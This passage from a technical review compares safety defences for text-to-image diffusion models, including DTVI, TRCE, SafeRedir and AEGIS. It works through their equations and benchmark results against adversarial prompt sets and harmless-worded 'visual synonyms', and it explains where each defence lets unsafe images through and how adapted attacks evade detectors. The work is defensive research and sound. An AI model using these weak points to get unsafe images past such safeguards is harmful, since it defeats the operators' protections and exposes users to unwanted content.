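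An output edit is practical on a hosted service, where users can't reach the code. The operator can adjust its strength or add a concept without retraining the model. Computing CASteer's 210-pair nudity vectors for SDXL took 28 minutes on one GPU, whereas ForceForget's training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 12 GPU hours.

The operator can also compute new vectors after fine-tuning the model, though old ones may still work if the model has changed little. When Gaintseva and colleagues applied vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5, clipping reduced nudity detections from 485 to 9. But the share of inappropriate pictures across all seven categories fell only from 47.6% to 35.4%, so vectors for broader concepts may need recomputing even for a closely related model.

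## Is treating both text and image features better than treating one?

DTVI (Dual-Stage Textual and Visual Intervention) corrects the text embedding and then applies a version of CASteer inside the denoising network. Tan and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together, which shows what the second stage adds. TRCE, which consists of two weight edits, allows the same comparison. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for DTVI and 1.4 for TRCE, both from 2022.

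### DTVI's text stage

Unlike SAFREE, DTVI changes the whole sequence, including the end-of-text and padding embeddings. To prepare it, Tan and colleagues used a language model to generate pairs of unsafe and safe concepts for the seven I2P categories, then put them into prompt templates. The two prompts in a pair differ in one attribute, such as "naked" versus "clothed", so the difference between their embeddings should mostly reflect that attribute.

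The first step removes unsafe components. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups of points with flat boundaries, learns to tell the unsafe categories apart. For two categories $c$ and $j$, the vector $w_{c,j}$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards $c$. DTVI combines these vectors into one direction per category:

$$w_c = \frac{\tilde w_c}{\|\tilde w_c\|_2}, \qquad \tilde w_c = \sum_{j \neq c} w_{c,j} - \sum_{j \neq c} w_{j,c}$$

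It then subtracts the part of the text embedding $X$ that lies along each direction:

$$X' = X - \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} (X w_c)\, w_c^{\top}$$

Here $X$ has one row per token position, $C$ is the number of categories and $\lambda$ sets the strength. DTVI next multiplies $X'$ by $\|X\|_F / \|X'\|_F$, which restores the embedding's original overall size. ($\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.)

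The classifier sees only unsafe prompts during training. Its directions therefore describe how sexual content differs from violence or hate, and they may miss whatever all the harmful categories have in common. The next step can make up for this, because it uses the average difference $\bar\delta_c$ between the unsafe and safe embeddings of each category:

$$X'' = X' - \frac{\lambda \|X\|_F}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar\delta_c$$

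Finally, a cap limits the total change $\Delta = X'' - X$ to a fraction $\epsilon_f$ of the embedding's size:

$$X'' \leftarrow X + \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon_f \|X\|_F}{\|\Delta\|_F}\right)$$

Tan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon_f = 0.1$. In a made-up example, the embedding is a single vector of length 1, its first number measures unsafe content, and there is one category with $\bar\delta = (0.2, 0)$.

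| Step | Vector |
|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Remove the unsafe component | (0, 0.80) |
| Restore the length | (0, 1.00) |
| Steer away from unsafe examples | (−0.20, 1.00) |
| Cap the total change at 10% | (0.50, 0.82) |

The cap undoes most of the correction because it applies to the removal as well as the steering. An embedding with a smaller unsafe part, such as (0.06, 1.00), would lose all of that part and end at about (−0.04, 1.00). How much the text stage removes from a real prompt therefore depends heavily on the initial size of the unsafe part.

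Tan and colleagues varied both $\lambda$ and the cap, apparently on the P4D prompts with the visual stage switched on, since the default gives the same scores as the full method on that set. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the DSR from 65.79% to 86.61%, but raising it to 1.0 increased the DSR only to 86.73%. They take this to mean that the correction had already suppressed the dominant unsafe meaning. A simpler explanation is that the cap limits the correction. In the example, doubling $\lambda$ changes the final vector only from (0.50, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.80), because the cap allows no more. Loosening the cap kept raising the DSR, from 68.42% to 92.92% across the range tested, but the FID worsened from 15.37 to 27.68. DTVI's text stage therefore deliberately lets some unsafe meaning through to protect harmless pictures.

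### DTVI's visual stage

The visual stage is CASteer with clipping, using a separate steering vector $v_c$ for each category at every layer and denoising step:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{c=1}^{C} \max\big(0,\ \beta \langle h, v_c \rangle\big)\, v_c$$

The strength $\beta$ is 2, as Gaintseva and colleagues recommend. Tan and colleagues computed the vectors from pairs in which the unsafe prompt is the safe prompt with the concept appended.

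DTVI adds up the corrections, whereas CASteer averages the vectors or makes them perpendicular. Adding them can overshoot when categories overlap. If two categories had the same vector (1, 0), the output (3, 4) would become (−9, 4) instead of (−3, 4). "Violence" and "shocking" probably overlap to some extent, though Tan and colleagues don't report how much.

Tan and colleagues apply both stages to every prompt, harmless or not, because a defence that first checks whether a prompt is unsafe gives no protection when the check misses an unsafe one.

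### What each stage adds

The table gives the DSR on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one stage or both, and the effect on pictures generated from 3,000 COCO captions. LPIPS uses an image-recognition network to measure how different two pictures look. Here it compares each picture before and after the defence, and 0 means no difference.

| Stages in use | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
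|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 31.32 | – | – |
| Text | 80.00% | 55.62% | 26.96% | 54.19% | 30.86 | 19.30 | 0.40 |
| Visual | 73.97% | 90.00% | 68.75% | 77.57% | 31.03 | 12.66 | 0.26 |
| Both | 94.74% | 97.50% | 86.73% | 92.99% | 30.66 | 20.54 | 0.43 |

The text stage did slightly better than the visual stage on prompts from real users but much worse on adversarial prompts. The P4D percentages are consistent with about 115 unsafe images before the defence, of which 84 remained after the text stage alone. The visual stage alone left about 35 of 112, and both together left about 15 of 113. The undefended count seems to have varied by a few images between comparisons, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little on sets this small. NudeNet also gave lower nudity scores with either stage alone, so this part of the result doesn't rest entirely on Qwen2.5-VL,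 the automatic judge used for the DSR.

The text stage causes most of the damage to harmless pictures, even though it prevents fewer unsafe images on average than the visual stage. Adding the visual stage to the text stage raises DSR by nearly 39 points and increases FID only from 19.30 to 20.54. Adding the text stage to the visual stage raises DSR by about 15 points and increases FID from 12.66 to 20.54.

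That second trade-off might not be the best available. A stronger visual stage might reach the same DSR with less damage, but Tan and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 2. Gaintseva and colleagues report that strengths above 2 erased more in SDXL and SANA while image quality remained good. The DTVI ablation shows that two stages remove more than one at these settings, but without a comparison at equal image quality, it doesn't show that adding a second stage is the best way to get more safety.

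### Comparison with SafeRedir and other defences

Tan and colleagues also compared the full method with five others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SLD-MAX is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Method | I2P, sexual | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | −12.33% | 31.25% | 5.62% | 7.14% | 7.92% | 14.37 | 0.33 |
| UCE | 8.00% | 40.00% | 16.25% | −4.35% | 14.98% | 30.89 | 0.60 |
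| SafeGen | −37.64% | 37.04% | 78.85% | 29.82% | 27.02% | 17.04 | 0.46 |
| SLD-MAX | 84.51% | 87.50% | 43.12% | 52.25% | 66.85% | 24.87 | 0.53 |
| SafeRedir | 79.07% | 96.15% | 88.34% | 93.04% | 89.15% | 4.43 | 0.10 |
| DTVI | 94.74% | 98.75% | 97.50% | 86.73% | 94.43% | 20.54 | 0.43 |

DTVI had the highest average. It also had the highest DSR on the violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, though this was only 62.44%, compared with 50.00% for SLD-MAX. Over all seven I2P categories, DTVI averaged 88.56%, compared with 76.46% for SLD-MAX, 21.26% for UCE and 5.74% for ESD. DTVI's scores ranged from 77.78% for harassment to 100% for hate.

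SafeRedir came within about five points of DTVI on average and did better on P4D. It also changed harmless pictures far less, mainly because it intervenes only when its classifier detects an unsafe state. Its CLIP score on those pictures was 31.31, compared with 31.32 for the undefended model. An operator whose users mostly make harmless requests might well prefer SafeRedir.

*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses both text and image features, since its classifier reads the latent. The paper compares classifiers trained on different inputs to measure what the latent adds. The table gives their detection rates on MMA-Diffusion prompts, first averaged over all denoising steps and then with a prompt counted as detected if the classifier flagged it at any step.

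| Classifier input | Average over steps | At any step |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 51.68% | 93.50% |
| Latent | 42.37% | 90.12% |
| Text embedding and latent | 64.29% | 99.22% |
| Text embedding, latent and step number | 74.72% | 99.60% |

Text and image information complement each other in detection as well as in correction. In the early steps, the latent still looks like random noise, so the accuracy of the classifier that used only the latent was close to chance.

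Tan and colleagues argue that SafeRedir's detector limits how well it can protect. These rates suggest that the detector isn't the main problem on MMA-Diffusion. A 0.4% miss rate would mean about one missed prompt in 200, but SafeRedir's DSR on this set corresponds to about 19 unsafe images. Either the redirection failed after a correct detection, or the detection came too late in the run to change the image's content.

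Tan and colleagues discuss SAFREE as one of the methods that DTVI improves on, but they leave it out of the comparison. Including it would have been informative because SAFREE also has both a text stage and a visual stage. Its published results come from other models, prompt samples and judges, so they can't be compared directly with DTVI's.

These scores don't show how well DTVI would resist an attacker who knows how it works, because the adversarial prompts come from fixed sets that nobody optimised against it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested SafeRedir against an adapted attack that also tried to evade the classifier. It succeeded on 1.56% to 7.81% of prompts, depending on how much weight it gave to evasion, but the ordinary version of the same attack succeeded on 9.38%. The adapted attack was therefore probably weak, and these figures don't show how SafeRedir would hold up against a better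 one.

### Did some defences make the model less safe?

Tan and colleagues report at least one negative DSR each for ESD, UCE and SafeGen, which they attribute to the weight edits. They argue that unsafe and harmless concepts are entangled in the network, so suppressing one concept can shift nearby concepts and activate unsafe associations that had been inactive. DTVI avoids this risk because it does not edit the weights. Tan and colleagues did not test their explanation, for instance by checking which concepts had moved.

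Several of the negative scores represent very few images. UCE's −4.35% on P4D is consistent with 5 more unsafe images than the original 115, and ESD's −2.86% for harassment is consistent with one more. Only the negative scores of ESD and SafeGen on sexual prompts from I2P are larger. Tan and colleagues' manual check can't confirm an increase because it covers only images made after the defence, with no matching count for the undefended model.

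Other laboratories mostly found improvements. The table shows the ASR that Chen and colleagues measured with NudeNet on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.69% | 79.00% | 84.00% | 59.49% | 57.75% |
| ESD | 31.15% | 58.50% | 82.67% | 50.63% | 77.46% |
| UCE | 8.16% | 30.80% | 44.00% | 13.92% | 19.72% |
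| SafeGen | 11.39% | 0.40% | 8.70% | 13.75% | 21.98% |

UCE and SafeGen lowered the ASR on all five sets. ESD barely lowered it on I2P and P4D and raised it considerably on UnlearnDiffAtk. That increase is uncertain, because Bae and colleagues found that ESD roughly halved the ASR on the same set and model version.

Differences in set-up may explain much of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues had ESD and UCE erase all seven categories at once. They seem to have used the same models in their comparison on sexual content, since the scores for sexual prompts are identical to those in their seven-category test. An edit covering seven broad concepts may be weaker on each. SafeGen's result could depend on which model judges the images. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that SafeGen trains the self-attention layers to turn nudity into blurred or mosaic patterns. A general model such as Qwen2.5-VL might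 still recognise a blurred nude as sexual content even when a detector of exposed body parts finds nothing.

Weight edits can nevertheless increase unsafe output. In the I2P test by Gaintseva and colleagues, DoCo and a method called Ablating both raised the number of nudity detections, with Ablating raising it from 646 to 838. (The 838 figure also appears in the *SafeCtrl* results, so the two papers may be reporting the same measurement.) ESD and UCE reduced the count in the same test. The evidence supports testing each edited model before relying on it, but not Tan and colleagues' broader claim that methods acting during generation have a fundamental advantage.

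### TRCE builds both stages into the weights

TRCE's first stage edits the cross-attention key and value matrices in closed form, using the end-of-text embeddings of unsafe prompts. The second stage trains only the self-attention layers and the matrices that produce the cross-attention queries, mainly on the first half of the denoising steps.

Chen and colleagues first ran the original model on unsafe prompts and stored the latents from the early steps. For each stored latent, the original network then supplies an exaggerated unsafe prediction and an exaggerated safe one:

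$$f_{\text{unsafe}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \beta\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_m) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

$$f_{\text{safe}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \beta\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_s) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

Here $c_m$ is the unsafe prompt, $c_s$ is its safe counterpart and $\beta$ is 15. Training moves the new network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ towards the safe target and away from the unsafe one by minimising

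$$L_{\text{erase}} = \max\big(\|\hat\epsilon - f_{\text{safe}}\|_2^2 - \|\hat\epsilon - f_{\text{unsafe}}\|_2^2 + m,\ 0\big)$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.01. Suppose the original network predicts 0.15 for one number without a prompt, 0.20 with the unsafe prompt and 0.10 with the safe one. The targets are then 0.90 and −0.60. A prediction of 0.20 has a loss of 0.64 − 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.16, while a prediction of 0.14 is already slightly closer to the safe target and has a loss of 0. The exaggerated targets give training a clear direction, but the network doesn't have to reach them.

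A second loss term penalises changes to the network's unprompted predictions from ordinary latents. Removing this term lowered the average ASR on adversarial prompts from 1.33% to 0.27% but worsened the FID from 12.08 to 14.64. The second stage took about 300 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The table gives the ASR for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Stages in use | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
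|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.69% | 79.00% | 84.00% | 59.49% | 57.75% | – | 30.97 |
| Text | 5.05% | 7.80% | 8.00% | 11.39% | 11.97% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| Visual | 13.86% | 35.00% | 48.00% | 26.76% | 35.00% | 11.03 | 31.04 |
| Both | 1.29% | 1.40% | 2.00% | 1.27% | 0.70% | 12.08 | 30.71 |

Using both stages again did better than using one on every set, but here the text stage was stronger than the visual stage. The order was the same when Chen and colleagues erased all seven I2P categories together. The share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 35.6% to 3.6% with the text stage, 12.0% with the visual stage and 2.0% with both. Text correction can evidently work well. DTVI's text stage works under a tight cap on how much it can change, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to 300 unsafe prompts with no such cap.

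Chen and colleagues also made the comparison missing for DTVI. They varied $\eta$, the weight the first stage gives to preserving harmless prompts. A larger $\eta$ makes the edit weaker.

| Setting | ASR, adversarial average | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stage only, strong edit ($\eta = 0.002$) | 4.91% | 13.87 | 30.24 |
| Both stages, gentle edit ($\eta = 0.02$) | 2.36% | 11.67 | 30.90 |

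A gentle text edit combined with a visual stage was safer and less damaging than a strong text edit alone. This is the best evidence that splitting the intervention between two stages has a benefit beyond intervening more. The comparison covers only one old model, and nobody has repeated it with a different judge.

### Do the stages help each other?

If two safeguards fail independently, the share of unsafe images that gets past both should be the product of the shares that get past each. If one lets through half and the other a fifth, together they should let through a tenth. They should let through more than that if they fail on the same difficult prompts. The table applies this calculation to DTVI and TRCE, counting the undefended model's unsafe images as 100%.

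| Method and test set | Left by text stage | Left by visual stage | Expected for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTVI, I2P sexual | 20.0% | 26.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| DTVI, MMA-Diffusion | 44.4% | 10.0% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| DTVI, P4D | 73.0% | 31.3% | 22.8% | 13.3% |
| TRCE, I2P sexual | 14.6% | 40.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| TRCE, MMA-Diffusion | 9.9% | 44.3% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| TRCE, P4D | 9.5% | 57.1% | 5.4% | 2.4% |

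In five of the six cases, the combination did better than it would have if the two stages worked independently. Some of these differences are only a few images, but TRCE's MMA-Diffusion set had 1,000 prompts, and Chen and colleagues found 14 unsafe images there, compared with about 35 expected under independence. Each stage seems to make the other more effective.

Adding a second defence doesn't always help. Liu, Chen and colleagues added SafeRedir to ConceptPrune, a method that removes selected neurons, and the success rate of an attack optimised against the defended model fell from 100% to about 17%. But the rate was only 9.38% with SafeRedir on the unedited model, so the combination was worse than SafeRedir alone.

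### Does the ablation show that unsafe meaning passes through cross-attention?

Tan and colleagues say DTVI's second stage helps because some unsafe semantics remain after the first stage and reach the image through cross-attention. The ablation is consistent with this explanation, but it measures how many images are unsafe, not what passes through the cross-attention layers.

One feature of DTVI gives the account weak support. Because of the clipping, the visual stage changes a cross-attention output only if that output has a positive dot product with an unsafe direction. Adding the visual stage to the text stage removed most of the remaining unsafe images, so some outputs must still have had a positive dot product after the text stage. But this also happens with harmless prompts. The visual stage alone gave an FID of 12.66 on everyday captions, which means that it often subtracted something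 from pictures with nothing unsafe in them. A positive dot product is therefore poor evidence that unsafe meaning from the prompt has survived.

The strength of the correction makes the result even harder to interpret. At $\beta = 2$, the visual stage reverses the unsafe component, which pushes the features away from nudity. This push could also counteract a nude figure developing from the latent without further influence from the text. In SDXL, CASteer left far more nudity when it only removed the component than when it reversed it, which suggests that much of the reduction in nudity comes from the push.

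The combination could also succeed just because the two corrections add up. Suppose an image is unsafe whenever the total push towards nudity exceeds 1, and a prompt produces a push of 2. If the text and visual stages each remove 0.7, either one alone leaves 1.3 and fails. Together they leave 0.6 and succeed, but so would two corrections of the same size that both acted on the text. A second safeguard can help without changing the image features. *DiSCO* (2026) presents a defence that changes only the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. Adding it to existing defences reduced the ASR by a further 52.5% in relative terms, compared with a 37.3% reduction on undefended models.

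TRCE's second, visual stage trains the network's predictions both with the unsafe prompt and with no prompt, starting from latents in which an unsafe picture has begun to form. Part of the benefit may come from making the network less able to continue such a picture, regardless of the text. Chen and colleagues believe this stage is weak on its own because the prompt's meaning brings sexual content back in the later steps. If so, cross-attention would clearly be acting as a channel, but they did not test this by withholding the text from those steps. Their explanation also fits poorly with the finding that, in the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text has most of its effect in the first 10 to 20 of 50 steps.

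Chen and colleagues' experiment with the end-of-text embeddings is more direct evidence than either ablation, because it changed only the cross-attention weights, and nudity disappeared and returned as they changed. A similar test could settle the question for DTVI. With the text stage active, researchers could run the visual stage at $\beta = 1$, which removes the unsafe component without pushing the features in the opposite direction, and compare the result with removing equally large components in random directions. They could also, from the first step onwards, replace the cross-attention outputs for a cleaned unsafe prompt with those for a matching safe prompt. If the unsafe images then disappeared, the cleaned embedding must still have been supplying the information that produced them.

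## What happens when the wording is harmless but the image is not?

DTVI, TRCE and most of the other defences above start from phrases or prompts that name an unsafe concept, and they address residual unsafe semantics in the text embedding. But a model can also produce an unsafe picture from harmless wording. The denoising network supplies the unsafe content, because it learned in training that such wording often goes with unsafe pictures. Cleaning the text more thoroughly does not prevent this, because the wording has no unsafe meaning to remove.

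### Unsafe pictures without unsafe words

A harmless prompt can produce an unsafe image without any attack. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with only a nationality and the word "body". They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries and checked them for nudity with NudeNet. On average, 35% of the pictures showed nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%. The training data probably explains this. When they searched it for the 100 images closest to the phrase for Japan, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Han and Li cite earlier work in which art-related words had a similar effect.

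Ambiguous words provide a parallel unrelated to safety. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, depicted the wrong meaning of ambiguous words in 63.0% of their test pictures, for example when "lavender" in a prompt clearly meant a colour. When they rescaled the ambiguous word's attention weights differently in each of the model's 128 cross-attention heads, the error rate fell to 15.9%. The text embedding was the same in both cases, so it must have allowed either meaning, and the way the denoising network used it determined which one appeared.

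Huang and colleagues studied visual synonyms, whose wording is harmless but whose pictures are not. They compare such a prompt, $c_{\text{syn}}$, with an explicit prompt $c_{\text{exp}}$ and a similarly worded harmless prompt $c_{\text{ben}}$. The text embedding of a visual synonym must be closer to the harmless prompt than to the explicit one by some margin $\delta$:

$$\cos\big(E(c_{\text{syn}}), E(c_{\text{ben}})\big) - \cos\big(E(c_{\text{syn}}), E(c_{\text{exp}})\big) \ge \delta$$

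The picture, however, must move away from the harmless one and towards the explicit one.

This definition doesn't guarantee that the embedding is free of unsafe meaning. Suppose the harmless embedding is (1, 0), the explicit one is (0, 1) and the visual synonym is (0.95, 0.31). The synonym's similarity is 0.95 to the harmless prompt and 0.31 to the explicit one. It is closer to the harmless prompt by 0.64, but it still has a component of 0.31 in the explicit direction, which guidance can amplify. Such overlap is plausible between phrases that describe similar-looking things, because CLIP learned from pictures. A prompt may therefore both contain a trace of unsafe meaning and depend on the network to develop it.

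### Measuring similarity to an unsafe reference

AEGIS, the defence that Huang and colleagues developed, looks for the unsafe concept in the network's features instead of the text. For each concept, it uses a reference generation from a plain description, such as "A photo of a nude person". It then compares the features of any other prompt's generation with those of the reference at the same layer $l$ and denoising step $t$:

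$$S_{l,t}(c) = \cos\big(h_{l,t}(c),\ h_{l,t}(c_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

To compare groups of prompts, Huang and colleagues rescaled the similarities so that harmless prompts score 0 and explicit prompts score 1 at every step. If harmless prompts have a similarity of 0.20 and explicit ones 0.60, a visual synonym with a similarity of 0.25 scores (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or about 0.13. One with a similarity of 0.55 scores about 0.88.

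In Stable Diffusion 1.4, visual synonyms scored close to the harmless prompts in the early steps, but their scores rose sharply in the middle of the run and approached those of the explicit prompts. Huang and colleagues call this delayed convergence. The rescaled scores don't show how large the differences were, since a small change in similarity looks large when harmless and explicit prompts are close together.

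The text may act early even though convergence is delayed. In the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, withholding the text after the first 10 to 20 of 50 steps made little difference to the images produced from everyday prompts. The prompt may likewise determine the shapes in an unsafe picture early on, with the similarity rising only once they become recognisable. If so, the measurement shows when a defence can detect the problem, but the best time to prevent it could be earlier.

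*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports a related pattern in a comparison of sexual prompts from I2P with adversarial Ring-A-Bell versions of them. The two groups' text embeddings were clearly separate, but the noise that the network predicted for them overlapped strongly. The Ring-A-Bell prompts were not visual synonyms, so the result supports only the general point that prompts with different embeddings can lead to similar denoising.

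### Finding the attention heads

Comparing every layer at every step produces a long list of similarities for each prompt. To find the informative ones, Huang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a prompt was a visual synonym ($y_i = 1$) or harmless ($y_i = 0$). They used a version called the Lasso, which minimises

$$\sum_i \big[-y_i \log \hat y_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_{l,t} |\eta_{l,t}|$$

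where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $\eta_{l,t}$ is the coefficient for layer $l$ at step $t$. The first sum penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises every coefficient that isn't zero, so the regression keeps only those that improve the predictions enough to be worth the penalty.

In a regression trained on explicit I2P prompts, the large coefficients appeared early and in many layers. In a separate regression trained on visual synonyms, they were concentrated in deep cross-attention layers.

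Huang and colleagues kept the top 5% of layers and repeated the analysis for individual attention heads. They compared each head's contribution $v_m$ to the layer's output with its contribution in the reference generation, then added up the absolute values of each head's coefficients over all steps. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total. They call these the semantic-injecting heads.

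The 70% is a share of the regression coefficients, not of the unsafe content. The Lasso also tends to produce concentrated results by design. If two heads always have identical similarities, coefficients of 1 and 0 give the same predictions and penalty as 0.5 and 0.5, so the regression can ignore one head even though it is just as informative. Many similarities are probably nearly identical from one step to the next. The training data also included only 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts per concept, while the 16 cross-attention layers alone provide 800 similarities in a 50-step run. Another sample of prompts might well lead to a somewhat different set of heads.

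The selected heads do respond to unsafe images, however. Huang and colleagues mixed unsafe and harmless prompts and, for each of five heads, took the 20 generated images most similar to the reference. The table shows how many of these 100 cases were unsafe.

| Concept and unsafe prompts | Top five heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, visual synonyms | 96 | 19 |
| Nudity, visual synonyms | 100 | 9 |
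| Violence, I2P | 100 | 56 |
| Nudity, I2P | 100 | 63 |

The heads selected by regression on visual synonyms also detected explicit prompts, which were not in the regression data. Some of the gap may come from the choice of mixture. If the I2P mixtures contained all 300 unsafe and 200 harmless prompts that Huang and colleagues collected, about 60% of cases picked at random would be unsafe, which is roughly the result for the random heads. In example pictures, the top heads gave high attention weights to areas showing blood or bare skin, while the random heads focused on the background.

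### Pushing a head away from the reference

AEGIS intervenes at 9% of the attention heads for nudity and 11% for violence. At every denoising step, it changes each selected head's contribution to

$$v_m' = v_m - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v_m\|\,\hat a_m$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the direction of the reference contribution, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $\omega$ decides how much of that strength to apply:

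$$\omega = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(v_m, \hat a_m)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

A contribution that points away from the reference has a negative cosine, so the gate is 0 and nothing changes. For nudity, $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.01.

Suppose the contribution is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the reference direction is (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, far above 0.01, so the gate is fully open. AEGIS subtracts 6 × 5 = 30 from the first number and gets (−27, 4), whereas CASteer at its usual strength of 2 would give (−3, 4). AEGIS therefore does much more than remove the unsafe component. The new contribution is more than five times as long as the old one and points almost directly away from the reference.

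With $\beta$ at 0.01, the gate works almost like an on-off switch, although Huang and colleagues describe it as adaptive, with gentle corrections for borderline cases. Only contributions at an angle between about 89.4 and 90 degrees to the reference get a partial correction. The contribution (0.1, 5) is almost perpendicular to the reference, but its cosine of 0.02 is enough to open the gate fully, which changes it to (−29.9, 5).

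At $\beta = 1$, the rule is the same as CASteer's clipped correction with strength $\alpha$, applied to a single head. The two examples would then give (−15, 4) and (−0.5, 5). Huang and colleagues report that AEGIS does not fully remove the unsafe content as $\beta$ approaches 1. Typical cosines are therefore probably small, and removal seems to require a strong correction even when a head resembles the reference only slightly.

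The pseudocode for AEGIS doesn't make clear whether the reference contribution depends on the current picture. It computes the contribution from that picture's queries and the reference prompt, but according to a comment, the program can store the result and reuse it for other pictures. In a self-attention head, only a separate reference generation makes sense, because these heads don't take the text as input.

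### Results on Stable Diffusion

Huang and colleagues compared AEGIS with 16 other defences. The table gives the ASR for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the CLIP score and FID on 1,000 everyday captions. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder, and SafeGuider uses the end-of-text embedding to recognise unsafe prompts, then alters them. Receler adds a small trained module to the network. SAeUron and CAD suppress internal features or components associated with the unwanted concept.

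| Method | Visual synonyms | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| ESD-u | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 30.58 | 69.41 |
| SAeUron | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 29.32 | 80.42 |
| SLD-Strong | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 29.44 | 72.77 |
| Safe-CLIP | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 30.48 | 67.30 |
| SAFREE | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 30.48 | 68.09 |
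| SafeGuider | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 30.27 | 68.38 |
| UCE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 28.22 | 110.35 |
| SafeGen | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 30.74 | 67.59 |
| Receler | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 30.13 | 70.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 28.80 | 77.37 |
| CAD | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 30.90 | 68.31 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 30.63 | 72.25 |
| AEGIS | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 30.21 | 68.99 |

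Three other methods had ASRs between 0.73 and 0.83 on visual synonyms. Huang and colleagues excluded SalUn because it damaged the images too much. AEGIS had the lowest ASR on every set except Ring-A-Bell, where AdvUnlearn, Receler and CAD did better. Its FID was almost the same as the undefended model's, and its CLIP score was 0.64 lower. CAD preserved image quality slightly better but let through more visual synonyms.

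SAFREE cut the ASR of visual synonyms by more than half. It looks for tokens close to a set of unsafe keywords in the embedding space, and Yoon and colleagues supported this approach by showing that Ring-A-Bell prompts tend to be closer to the keywords than everyday captions are. Visual synonyms should resemble everyday captions in this respect, so the drop in ASR is unexpected. The comparison can't show whether their embeddings contain some unsafe meaning after all or SAFREE's correction inside the denoising network accounts for the drop.

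The differences between the best methods are smaller than they look. The test set has only 89 visual synonyms for nudity, so an ASR of 0.03 means three pictures, compared with 10 for ConceptPrune and 15 for AdvUnlearn. Huang and colleagues also counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet found exposed feet, armpits or a belly, which made up 20 of AdvUnlearn's 26 detections on these prompts. If only chests, genitals and buttocks count, the undefended model has 122 detections, SAFREE 27, AdvUnlearn 6, Receler 5, and ConceptPrune and AEGIS 4 each, so AEGIS has no clear lead by this stricter measure.

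For violence, AEGIS reduced the attack success rate on visual synonyms from 0.65 to 0.00, with an FID of 66.70. Safe-CLIP and SLD-Strong each reduced it to 0.05, and SAFREE to 0.08. Safe-CLIP, which had an FID of 67.30, changes only the text encoder, so a defence can stop most of these prompts without using the partly generated image.

Huang and colleagues repeated the search for heads on Stable Diffusion 2.1, another 2022 model. There, AEGIS reduced the ASR on visual synonyms from 0.54 to 0.02 for nudity and from 0.51 to 0.04 for violence. On Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, the ASR fell from 0.82 to 0.17. AEGIS also helped on FLUX.1, but it left many more unsafe pictures than on Stable Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, each picture took 3.99 seconds with AEGIS and 3.11 without it, compared with 4.43 with SAFREE and 11.60 with SAeUron. The ASR stayed near zero against an attacker who knew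 how AEGIS worked, but the developers tested only one such attack, which they designed themselves, so a better one might still succeed.

A defence against visual synonyms could easily suppress harmless pictures that resemble unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts about subjects such as a chef chopping tomatoes or a mannequin in beige clothing. AEGIS had the highest CLIP scores, at 35.32 for the nudity lookalikes and 34.77 for the violence lookalikes, compared with 33.12 and 33.26 for the undefended model. There is no obvious reason why a safeguard should make harmless pictures match their prompts better, and with just five prompts per concept, chance could explain the difference. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often AEGIS would interfere with legitimate requests.

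### How far can training the text encoder go?

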